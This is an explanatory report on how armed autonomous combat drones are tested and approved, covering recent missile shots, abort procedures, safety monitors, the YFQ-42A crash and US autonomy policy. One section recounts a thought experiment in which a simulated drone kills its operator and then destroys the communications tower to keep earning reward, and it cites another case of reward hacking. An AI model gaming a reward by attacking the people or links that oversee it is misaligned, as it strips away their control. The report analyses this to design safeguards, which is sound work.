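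The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards and launched the missile over the Mojave Desert at a digital target. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes Anduril's Mark Shushnar as saying that the company's Lattice software "ingested a target track", an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. The word "ingested" suggests that the software received the target's position as data and did not have to find the target with a sensor.

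In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), General Wilsbach made the stronger-sounding claim that the missile "was tracking the target". He gave no details, citing security. A radar seeker can't detect an aircraft that exists only as data, so the missile was presumably steering by simulated target information. If so, the test was still useful, because the missile did more than drop from the aircraft and fly straight.

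None of the U.S. Air Force's announcements mentions dropping an inert missile before the live shot. In February, its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* said the team was studying safe separation, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* identifies the missiles on those flights as Captive Air Training Missiles, which are built to stay attached. The team may have dropped an inert missile without announcing it, or it may have relied on calculations and the AIM-120's long record on other aircraft. The Air Force credits the test unit at Edwards with refining and validating the models needed for a safe firing, which fits the second explanation. If the team skipped the inert drop, the July flight combined the first separation with the first motor ignition, which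 would have made a collision harder to diagnose.

### Live or inert

Reports disagree about whether the missile was live. Breaking Defense called it a live munition. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) cited yellow and brown bands on the missile in the launch photograph as signs of an explosive warhead and a fuelled motor. But an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis, writing for Military Times, that the AIM-120 was inert.

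Probably only the warhead was inert, since the missile flew under its own power. Replacing the warhead is ordinary practice in launch tests. The Test Pilot School tells testers to use an inert one or to fill the space with instruments that transmit data. Because the target was digital, a live warhead would have had nothing to destroy and would only have added danger.

The yellow band is the best evidence against an inert warhead, and nobody has publicly explained it. The missile may have carried a small explosive charge so that range staff could destroy it in flight, or technicians may have converted a live round and left its markings on. The spokesperson was more likely to know than anyone looking at a photograph, so "inert warhead, live motor" is the better description, though the Air Force has not used those words.

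### The YFQ-42A

General Atomics' YFQ-42A took longer to fire a missile. It did not fly for about a month after the April crash, resuming in May. In mid-July, Trevithick noted that nobody outside the programme had yet seen it carry a weapon. It later flew with inert missiles, and the Air Force says these flights tested both its handling and the data link to the weapon.

On 30 November the Air Force announced that the aircraft had fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, also reports that the shot was against a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Air Force policy leaves the decision to fire to a human operator, but the public accounts do not describe what the operator did or state whether the warhead was live.

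Rogoway points out that none of the other CCA-type aircraft had fired a missile from a bay, so this shot is the most informative of the recent ones about separation. The doors opened, the ejector worked and the motor lit at a safe distance, at least at one speed and height. The shot is little evidence that a launch would be safe in a hard turn, when the bay is accelerating as the missile leaves it.

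### The shots at real aircraft

Turkey and Australia had already fired at real targets. Trevithick reports that Baykar's Kizilelma launched two Gökdoğan missiles, one at a target drone, and that an MQ-28 hit a jet-powered Phoenix target drone with an AIM-120. He dates the Turkish shot to December 2025, but La Nouvelle Tribune dates it to late November, which fits Baykar's 30 November announcement.

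Boeing's account of the Australian shot is unusually clear about the human role. An operator aboard an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, took charge of the MQ-28 and authorised the engagement. A crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data. Baykar, by contrast, said Kizilelma used its own radar.

| Aircraft | Date | Weapon | Target | Who authorised firing | Published details |
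|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma | Late November 2025 | Gökdoğan | Real target drone | Unclear from press reports | Result, video, radar used |
| MQ-28 | Around 9 December 2025 | AIM-120 | Real jet target drone | Operator aboard an E-7A | Result, role of each aircraft |
| YFQ-44A | Announced 15 July 2026 | AIM-120, warhead reportedly inert | Digital | An operator who tasked the aircraft | Test stages, photographs, outline of the sequence |
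| YFQ-42A | Announced 30 November 2026 | AIM-120, warhead unspecified | Digital | A human operator, under Air Force policy | Test stages, launch from the bay |

With a real target, unlike a digital one, the missile's seeker has to pick out a real reflection, and the missile has to follow an object whose exact path nobody programmed into it. The American programme could have tested some of this without a live warhead or a hit. Defense News' *Eagle II gets its claws* (2022) describes the first missile shot from the F-15EX, a crewed fighter. The jet's sensors found a target drone over the Gulf of Mexico, the crew fired an AIM-120, and the Air Force, once satisfied, ended the missile's flight early.

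A digital target is a good place to start because it puts nothing else in the air for a missile or an errant aircraft to hit, so its use does not show that the American aircraft are less safe or behind. The Turkish and Australian shots are stronger evidence that the weapon system works against an aircraft, while the American announcements are more useful for understanding the steps before the shot.

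### How far the evidence goes

All four aircraft have now carried a missile and launched it without obvious damage. Their links carried the necessary commands, and each aircraft completed at least one engagement sequence. For the two American aircraft, these results give some support to premise 1 with a weapon aboard. They give much less support to premise 6 (no release without an authorised human's action), because a successful ordered launch is poor evidence that the aircraft won't launch without an order.

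The shots show almost nothing about reliability. By the formula for trials without failures, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%, and results from four different aircraft cannot be pooled. The governments and companies chose what to announce, and they have not published how many attempts they abandoned or how close each missile came to the aircraft during launch.

Target identification remains largely untested. The American shots involved no physical aircraft to identify, and in the Australian shot a crewed fighter supplied the track. Kizilelma's radar found its target, but a target drone in cleared airspace is far easier to recognise than a hostile jet among airliners and friendly fighters.

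None of the published accounts mentions jamming of the operator's link or the missile's. A shot under jamming would show whether the operator's consent lapses when the link breaks and what the missile does when its updates stop. The team could test both with a digital target and an inert warhead.

A single shot cannot reveal the problems that arise when several aircraft engage together. Two CCAs might fire at the same target and leave another unengaged, or one might launch across the other's path. The Australian shot involved three aircraft on one side, but only one fired, at a single target. A team could begin with two CCAs and two digital targets, keep the missiles attached, and check that each aircraft requests permission to fire at a different target.

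## What a test team does when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly

Premise 7 is that the team will notice and stop unexpected behaviour in time. Behaviour is unexpected when it departs from the prediction the team wrote before the flight. The prediction has to be written down because people who have just watched a strange manoeuvre can easily convince themselves they more or less expected it.

### Unexpected, faulty or unsafe

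Unexpected behaviour often comes with a malfunction or with danger, but it can occur without either.

| What happens | Unexpected? | Malfunction? | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temperature sensor with a known fault fails again, as the test card said it might | No | Yes | No |
| The jet approaches its target from below, not from behind as predicted, and stays within every limit | Yes | No | No |
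| Every part works, but the jet passes 300 feet from a chase aircraft instead of the predicted 1,500 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A control surface jams and the jet rolls towards its leader | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approach from below is a surprising tactic, but it breaks no rule and may be a good one. The team still stops the build-up, because it now has less reason to trust the model that produced its predictions. Suppose the team was 95% sure the model was good, and that a good model would miss by this much one time in 50 and a bad one half the time. After the miss, the team's confidence should fall to 0.95 × 0.02 ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 43%. The next test point is more hazardous, and the team planned it when its confidence was 95%.

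The Air Force Test Center has a narrower term, "unexpected test event", for anything that affects the continued safe execution of a test. Its examples include unplanned damage, a broken safety limit, a hazard that occurs more often than anticipated and an "unfavorable" departure from simulation. A harmless surprise might not qualify, so a team testing learned software should agree beforehand to stop the build-up for harmless surprises too. It can also be hard to tell which surprises are favourable. If a jet turns more tightly than predicted, the same prediction error could lead to an overloaded wing at the next speed, even though the tighter turn looks like an improvement.

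It is also harder to predict where learned software will behave unexpectedly. Michael O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, warns in a Breaking Defense op-ed that AI can behave in undesired ways even within the bounds of acceptable performance. A team that concentrates on the edges of the flight envelope may therefore miss problems in the middle.

### The order of response

Edwards Air Force Base's *Test Control and Conduct* (2019) defines the radio calls that crews and engineers there use to stop a test. "Abort" means that the aircraft will exceed a planned limit and the crew must start the recovery manoeuvre immediately. "Knock-it-off" means that a dangerous situation is developing and everyone taking part must stop manoeuvring, fly safely and keep clear of each other. "Skip it" stops a weapon attack that will not achieve its purpose.

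Crews of ordinary test aircraft also say "terminate" when a test point is not worth finishing. The rules forbid this use in tests of remotely piloted aircraft and weapons. In weapons tests, range staff use "terminate" to mean ending the flight of a drone or weapon, so saying it casually could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

A test team could respond to unexpected behavior by an armed autonomous aircraft in the following order. The order itself is a synthesis, since no air force appears to have published one for such aircraft.

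| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call a halt | Someone calls "abort" or "knock-it-off" | Documented at Edwards |
| 2. Make the weapon safe | The operator withdraws consent and the firing circuit opens | Synthesis; "skip it" is the nearest documented call |
| 3. Disengage the mission autonomy | The flight control software levels the wings | Documented for the X-62A's safety trips; synthesis for an uncrewed jet |
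| 4. Hold | The jet circles in a safe area while the team works out what happened | Synthesis, borrowed from lost-link procedures |
| 5. Recover | The jet flies home by a route that keeps its nose away from people | Synthesis; Edwards test cards give recovery procedures only for single manoeuvres |
| 6. Terminate | Range safety staff end the flight | Documented in range standards |

The test team takes quick, reversible actions early and leaves termination for last because it can't be undone. The team opens the firing circuit before disengaging the mission autonomy because the jet may swing its nose across other aircraft as it levels out. Opening the circuit takes a fraction of a second, and the team loses at most a test point.

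Under the Edwards rules, anyone in the control room may recommend stopping a test point. The remote pilot or the crew of a chase aircraft may take control for safety reasons without the control room's agreement. Operators should be equally free to withdraw consent.

### A wrong turn near the range edge

A jet carrying an AIM-120 is flying at 250 metres per second, parallel to the edge of the cleared area and 16 kilometres inside it. The operator is holding down the consent switch for a shot at a target drone ahead. The mission autonomy then turns the jet 60 degrees at 3 g, towards a light aircraft outside the range. Each message takes one second to travel between the jet and the ground, and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react.

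| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The turn begins |
| 1.6 | The heading leaves the 10-degree band on the test card |
| 2.6 | The control room's display shows the deviation |
| 4.1 | The operator releases the consent switch and calls "abort" |
| 5.6 | The last consent message expires and the firing circuit opens |
| 7.0 | The command to disengage the mission autonomy arrives |
| 9.4 | Without that command, the nose would now point at the light aircraft |
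| 10.0 | The display shows whether the jet is responding |
| 15.3 | If it is not, it reaches the line where the geofence should turn it back |
| 31.5 | If the geofence fails too, it reaches the termination line, 10.1 kilometres from the edge |

The firing circuit opens 3.8 seconds before the jet points at the wrong aircraft. If the operator waited three seconds for the test conductor to confirm the problem, the margin would shrink to 0.8 seconds. The operator should therefore withdraw consent before speaking, which reverses steps 1 and 2 whenever one person has to do both.

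The order should change again if the jet is closer to the edge. If the geofence has failed and the turn begins 11.5 kilometres from the edge, the jet reaches the termination line after 10.7 seconds. The team would not know whether the disengage command had worked until 0.7 seconds before that, which leaves no time to try holding or recovery. Range safety staff should prepare to terminate as soon as they hear "abort", and terminate at the line unless they can see the jet turning back.

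Once a launch has passed the point of irreversible commit, opening the circuit may no longer stop the missile, so the most useful action is to point the jet back into the cleared area. If a crewed fighter is close by, its pilot should move away before anyone disengages software that may be keeping the two aircraft apart.

The team had time in this example because the jet had to turn. If the light aircraft had been straight ahead, behind the drone, the software could have switched targets without visibly changing the jet's flight. The team therefore can't rely on Premise 7 alone to prevent a wrong release, and the consent conditions and interlocks have to work even if nobody notices anything.

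### Abort criteria and the problem of noticing

An abort criterion is a measurable value, set before the flight, at which the team stops the test. Flight test cards at Edwards must list the abort tolerances for each manoeuvre and the recovery procedure. Setting the tolerances in advance lets independent reviewers challenge them, and the team doesn't have to debate whether 12 degrees off course is serious while the jet is still turning.

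Under the Edwards criteria, testers must stop if they can no longer monitor a parameter that the safety plan lists as critical, even if the aircraft seems fine. They must also stop if the data suggest that the next manoeuvre might break a limit.

A tight tolerance catches trouble earlier but causes more false alarms. In the timed example, suppose turbulence makes the measured heading vary with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and the computer checks it once a second. Random variation alone would exceed 10 degrees about three times an hour. Requiring three bad readings in a row would almost eliminate these false alarms if the readings were independent, but it would delay each real alarm by two seconds, which is more than half of the 3.8-second margin.

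Abort criteria also work only for things the team chose to measure. Heading is a late sign that the mission autonomy has picked the wrong contact, because the software makes its choice before the jet turns. Engineers could have the software report which contact it is pursuing and trigger an abort as soon as that differs from the approved target. This would gain several seconds, but the report comes from the software under test and may be wrong, so the team needs both the heading and the reported-contact criteria.

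### Statistically calibrated alerts

A person can monitor only a few numbers at once, and some dangers depend on a combination of them. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, a 2025 study by researchers at Stanford University, the US Air Force Academy and Edwards, tested a way to warn pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. The manoeuvre was a rudder doublet, in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. The study counted a run as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g.

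The method has four steps:

1. A computer simulates the manoeuvre many times with randomly varied aircraft characteristics, until it has collected 50 unsafe runs. It also keeps the safe ones.
2. A simple linear model learns to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from the last three readings, which are 0.05 seconds apart.
3. The monitor compares each predicted state with the stored examples. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.
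4. A technique called conformal prediction sets the score at which the alert sounds. The user chooses a miss rate, ε, which is the acceptable share of unsafe runs that get no alert at least a quarter of a second before the limit.

To set the threshold, the computer scores each of the *N* unsafe examples against the others and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the miss rate. With 50 examples and a miss rate of 10%, this is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the alert sounds when a new score is at or below the 46th. The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft is like another random draw from the simulator, but the errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

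The number of examples limits how low a miss rate the method can guarantee. For a miss rate of 1%, the formula gives position 51, but there are only 50 scores. The lowest rate that 50 examples can support is 1/51, or about 2%. A miss rate of one in 1,000 would need at least 999 unsafe examples, which are easy to collect in a simulator but would be unacceptably dangerous to collect in flight.

The researchers built the monitor from ten different sets of simulated data and tested it on 500 simulated runs. Its average miss rate stayed below the chosen maximum. It gave false alarms on fewer safe runs than three of the four alternatives, but it did not beat the fourth, a simpler score based only on predicted sideways acceleration, with an alert threshold calibrated in the same way. A simple score like this may therefore be enough when engineers can write down the safety limit, while the learned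 monitor is more promising for dangers that are hard to define.

The study, a self-described proof of concept, covered only one manoeuvre and used a simplified model of the aircraft and no flight data. A quarter of a second's warning would also be too short for the remote operator in the timed example, who would need 3.5 seconds to receive an alert, react and get a command back to the jet. On an uncrewed aircraft, the alert would have to trigger an automatic recovery or come much earlier, when predictions are less accurate.

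### Hamilton's thought experiment

Calling a halt also assumes the software will not interfere with the people who call it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that did. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. He said that after its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

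News outlets reported this as a real experiment. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He called it a thought experiment from outside the military and maintained that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore no evidence about how any drone behaves, but the argument behind it can still be checked:

1. Training gives the software points for destroying targets.
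2. The operator's refusals cost it points.
3. The software can attack the operator or the link, and in the simulator this ends the refusals.
4. Training tries such attacks often enough to find that they raise the score.
5. No penalty outweighs the gain.
6. Training therefore produces software that attacks the operator or the link.

Suppose a drone has ten missiles and ten targets worth one point each, and its operator refuses permission to strike three. Obeying earns seven points. If the drone uses one missile on the operator, it can destroy nine targets and earn nine points. A five-point penalty for killing the operator reduces this to four, so obeying now scores higher. But using that missile on the operator's communications tower still earns nine. Designers can keep adding penalties, but each one will block only a method that somebody thought of.

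Software trained to maximize a score can learn to do so without doing what its designers intended. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI described software that learned to score highly in a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same targets, without finishing the race. The X-62A's early simulated dogfights had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the software could similarly have learned to win with maneuvers that would overload a real aircraft.

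Premise 3 is the least likely to hold for a well-designed combat aircraft. Hamilton's drone could evidently fire unless someone told it not to. If every shot needs new consent, destroying the communications tower stops the drone from firing and earning more reward. The consent circuit has to be outside the learned software, and the simulator has to include it so that training never rewards an attack on the link.

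Rewarding only the shots that a person approves may still train the software to make refusal less likely, for example by presenting a doubtful track as a firm one, because it could earn ten points instead of seven if the operator never refused. Testers should compare the software's reported confidence with how often it is right.

Before training, independent reviewers can look for unintended ways to score, which addresses premises 1, 2 and 5. For premises 3 and 4, testers can simulate the operator's station, the tower and friendly aircraft as things the software can hit, then vary how often the operator refuses and check whether the drone's behavior towards any of these changes. If 300 independent runs show no change, the upper bound on the rate of such changes is about 1%. Freezing the network after training prevents it from learning a new method in flight.

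### The YFQ-42A accident

The best-documented recent accident to a collaborative combat aircraft had a much more ordinary cause. A YFQ-42A crashed at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued that day, reported no injuries and announced a pause in flying. The company declined to speculate about the cause and said it would gather data first. It also said its safeguards had worked as intended, but did not name them.

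Air Force Secretary Troy Meink responded the next day with "This is exactly why we test", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone wingman prototype crashes in California*. Ground testing of the YFQ-42A continued. That week, an Air Force unit flew the rival YFQ-44A from Edwards in an exercise.

The aircraft was a total loss, and General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident jointly. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the accident to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, and unnamed "technical authorities" evaluated and endorsed the changes. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) reports that flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash and a day before the company announced it.

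The reported fault was in the autopilot, not the mission autonomy, which is separate software from other companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The accident is therefore not evidence that an "AI pilot" crashed a jet. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this prototype.

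The company's news release does not give the size or direction of the error, but a calculation shows why weight matters just after take-off. If an autopilot set the wings to produce 10% less lift than the aircraft needed, and nothing corrected it, the aircraft would accelerate downwards at about 1 metre per second every second and be about 12 metres lower than planned after five seconds. An error in the centre of gravity can be worse, because the same movement of the controls pitches the nose up or down more than the software allows for.

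Edwards test cards record an aircraft's weight and balance, so a team could compare those figures with the autopilot's before every take-off. The comparison would catch an error only if the autopilot's figures were already wrong on the ground.

The accident also shows that the order of response assumes the flight control software is working. Disengaging the mission autonomy hands the aircraft to that software, which doesn't help if the software is at fault. A team that sees the jet failing to follow simple commands should skip that step and prepare to terminate the flight. Just after take-off, even that may be too slow, so the main protection is an empty area beneath the departure path.

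Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One that the crash supported the service's policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. His view is partly reasonable, since the crash hurt nobody and revealed a serious fault before the aircraft entered service. But one accident without casualties is weak evidence that the policy is safe, and an armed aircraft could have done more harm.

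### From the landing to the next flight

After an armed flight, the team must first make the missile safe, then preserve the evidence before anyone updates or restarts the aircraft's computers. It should copy the voice recordings and the recordings from the aircraft, the ground station and the range's radar. It should also save the exact version of everything that was running, including the network's weights, the settings and the mission file. A programme that changes its software every few days could easily overwrite the version that misbehaved. This list of what to preserve is a synthesis.

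Under the Air Force Test Center's documented procedure, the team first consults an independent test safety officer while the test is still on hold. The officer confirms whether the event counts as unexpected and informs the chain of command. Unrelated test points may continue if the team and the officer agree. It is hard to tell which test points are unrelated when the aircraft has a learned controller, because the same network makes all the decisions. The safest reading is that only flights with the mission autonomy switched off qualify.

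The team then amends its safety plan to describe the event, its causes and how the team proposes to resume testing. The amendment does not replace a formal accident investigation where the rules require one. A review board examines the changes, preferably with the same members as before. They will know the test well, but they approved a plan that did not cover the event, so adding at least one new reviewer would be sensible.

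According to Demsher, an independent reviewer has no vested interest in the test's success and was not directly responsible for preparing the test package. A person has a vested interest if the outcome would directly affect their finances, professional standing or reputation. By that standard, a joint review by an aircraft's maker and its customer is not obviously independent. The Air Force may have separately investigated the YFQ-42A crash, but it has not published such an investigation.

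Engineers should next try to reproduce the behaviour. They can replay the recorded sensor readings through the same software on the same type of computer and check whether it issues the same commands. They can also start a full simulation from the same conditions and check whether the jet makes the same turn. If only the replay reproduces the behaviour, the simulator is probably giving the software different inputs from those it received in flight. If the replay does not reproduce it, the cause may be timing, a hardware fault or something that nobody recorded.

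Once engineers can reproduce the turn, they can vary the conditions slightly to learn how common it is. Suppose it appears in 4% of the simulated runs. After a fix, 20 runs without the turn would prove little, because the old software would have had a 44% chance of producing the same result. It takes 74 such runs to reduce that chance below 5%, and about 3,000 to show that the new rate is below one in 1,000.

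The Test Center's rules allow the causes given in the amendment to be based on "either analysis or hypothesis", so a team can resume testing without proving what went wrong. This is practical for a conventional fault, because the next ground test will often expose a wrong hypothesis. It is riskier for a neural network, because retraining may fix the one failure that engineers have seen and leave similar ones in place. If the cause is still a hypothesis, the team should resume without a live weapon.

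Only the official who approved the test, or someone more senior, can authorise its resumption after a suspension for safety. For an armed autonomous aircraft, that official could reasonably ask for four things beyond the documented minimum:

- a reproduction of the behaviour, or a good explanation of why nobody can reproduce it;
- a repeat of the earlier tests with the corrected software;
- a new written prediction, with an abort criterion that would have caught the event sooner;
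- a restart from an earlier and less hazardous stage of the build-up, with an inert missile.

Later teams can also learn from the event. The 412th Test Wing (2023) requires test teams to review relevant lessons from similar tests in every safety plan, or to record that they found none. General Atomics' news release gives the cause of the YFQ-42A crash in a single sentence, but teams outside the programme would need to know how the autopilot error arose before they could check their own software for it.

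## Approval for operational trials

The seven premises support a claim about one shot, taken on one day by test specialists over a cleared range. Operational trials change most of those conditions. Squadron crews operate the aircraft, other pilots play an enemy who tries to deceive it, and some manoeuvres are unscripted. Before the trials can start, someone has to decide that developmental testing has found enough of the faults, which the US armed forces do at an operational test readiness review.

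### The readiness review

Each US service runs its own reviews. Attendees usually include the programme manager, the developmental testers, the operational test agency that will run the trial and the command that will use the aircraft. Reviews of the largest programmes may also include staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees operational testing across the Department of Defense.

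Reviewers go through the developmental test results, the remaining technical risks, the airworthiness and weapons safety approvals, and the entry criteria in the programme's test plan. They also check practical matters, such as whether the crews have finished training.

In the Air Force, a programme executive officer normally certifies that the system is ready for operational testing, and the head of the operational test organisation can accept or reject the certificate. Requiring both to agree helps because the programme executive officer has a schedule to keep, while the testers would lose scarce range time if the aircraft kept breaking.

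Few systems reach operational trials without unresolved faults. The Air Force puts a fault in Category I if it could cause death, severe injury or major damage, or critically restrict combat readiness. Category II covers the rest. Programmes routinely enter operational testing with Category II faults, and sometimes with a Category I fault that has a workaround. For an armed autonomous aircraft, reviewers should also ask which premise of the safety case the fault weakens. The decisions below are a synthesis, not an official rule.

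| Open fault | Carry it forward? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mission autonomy picks slow routes | Yes | Record it, so that crews can judge how much it matters |
| Sensor loses targets in heavy rain | Yes | Fly in clear weather and claim nothing about rain |
| Network once turned the wrong way, cause only suspected | Unarmed flights only | Restore weapons once engineers can explain the turn |
| Lost-link routine sometimes starts late | No | Fix it and repeat the tests with a broken link |
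| Release signal appeared on the ground without an order | No | Find the cause, whatever its category |

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the general rules for these trials, and the department's companion *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under the manual, test organisations should decide when to hold or repeat a readiness review based on an assessment of the risks to the mission or after a significant disruption to the programme. Retraining the network would be a good reason for another review.

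### A testing manual that leaves out reinforcement learning

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect in December 2024, and no later version appears to have replaced it. Much of it concerns data. Developers use one dataset to train a model, another to tune it and a third, which they share with the testers, to measure the result. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see. This set must include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs and should grow over time.

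Suppose a network identifies aircraft in infrared images and gets 1% of them wrong. It has only a 5% chance of classifying 300 test images without an error. But if the developers test 20 equally good versions on the same images, and the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 63%. That version would look better than the others, though its error rate would also be 1%.

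The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance range, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. This extends premise 7 (that the team will notice and stop unexpected behaviour) from engineers in a control room to an ordinary crew.

According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, live fire testing focuses mainly on vulnerabilities that could cause user casualties. An uncrewed jet has no users aboard, but an enemy can attack its software as well as its airframe, so the manual requires testing against methods such as data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, which deceives the finished model.

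However, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning. The department promised to add other methods once their test procedures had matured. The manual would probably cover a CCA's image recogniser. The general instruction would still cover an aircraft whose combat controller was trained by reinforcement learning, but testers would have no agreed procedure for judging the controller.

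A Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing (2025) fills part of the gap. It recommends safety-case-style arguments, run-time assurance and adversarial testing, and it mentions task-based certification. An air force could use task-based certification to clear a CCA to patrol and carry sensors long before clearing it to shoot.

### What Directive 3000.09 counts as autonomous

Even a well-tested aircraft may need policy approval. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If an operator can step in and stop it, the system is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator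 has selected.

A specific group means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a type of aircraft. On a plain reading, the definitions would classify possible CCA arrangements as follows.

| Arrangement | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator selects one aircraft; software flies to a firing position and times the launch | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Operator selects a particular flight of four; software decides which to attack first | Semi-autonomous | No |
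| Operator allows attacks on any aircraft of one type inside a box for half an hour | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software selects and fires unless the operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
| Operator selects every target today, but the jet also has a mode intended for autonomous attacks | Autonomous | Yes |

The directive helps clarify what "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters" can mean. A system can still be semi-autonomous if its software chooses when to fire, which fits the published accounts of the YFQ-44A's shot in July 2026. If the parameters described only a class of target, the same aircraft would be an autonomous weapon system.

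For both classes, the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 U.S. white paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to send an autonomous weapon, since the phrase does not require a person to control the weapon manually. The Air Force's promise that a human will make every release decision on CCA is therefore stricter than the directive, and the service could withdraw the promise without breaking departmental policy.

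### Realistic testing and a broken link

Both classes also need realistic developmental and operational testing against an opponent who adapts. Testers must look for behaviour nobody anticipated and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. A team can check reprogramming speed on the ground by timing a correction from the first report to a tested version.

After initial operational testing, any software change needs further checks to ensure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also identify any new operating states. For example, if an update lets a CCA continue its patrol after losing its link, where earlier versions always returned to base, "patrolling without a link" is a new state. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require tests of that state, or of the whole system if the update changes how the aircraft moves between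 states.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select and engage new targets by themselves if their communications link failed. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost communications. It includes communications failures among the faults that designers must guard against, and it requires a system that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended to stop or ask for more input.

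The definitions still have part of the old rule's effect. A CCA designed to choose new targets when someone jams its link can operate as an autonomous weapon system, so it would normally need senior review. Senior officials could approve the design, just as the 2012 version let them approve exceptions to its rule.

### The two senior reviews

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering.

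The officials first review a design and a set of plans. They check whether the design limits engagements to the time and area that the commander intends, and whether it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, the programme must have demonstrated that its displays, training and procedures let operators exercise judgment, and it must have a way to monitor changes in how and where people use the system.

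Four kinds of system are exempt from both reviews:

- semi-autonomous systems with no mode intended for autonomous attacks;
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging materiel (equipment rather than people);
- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging materiel;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

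The exemptions for defensive systems might cover a CCA that shoots down missiles aimed at its leader. An incoming missile is clearly materiel, but it is less clear that a crewed enemy fighter is. A programme that wants to rely on these exemptions for air combat should get a ruling before it designs the software.

A semi-autonomous CCA therefore needs neither review, although the programme should document why it is exempt before formal development and again before fielding. Even an autonomous weapon doesn't need the second review before a test shot, because "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The aircraft should already have passed the first review, if it needed one. Once a commander uses a prototype operationally, it counts as fielded under the directive, whatever the programme calls it.

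The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for allowing waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

It is hard to judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that no weapon had needed one by March 2019. In August 2023 an official said the process had begun but could not give details because they were classified. Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department had read the older directive as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous weapons at all, so reviews can discourage projects even if they never reject one.

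### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so it is not known whether the rules on testing have changed. The department may have missed the deadline or kept the result internal. It must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, so some lawmakers may know more than the public.

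The memorandum calls for both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and testing rigorously, without explaining which should take priority when they conflict. It orders standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, along with a plan that includes an AI test range. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. For a CCA, that would help testers know that the software in the trial is the software they approved.

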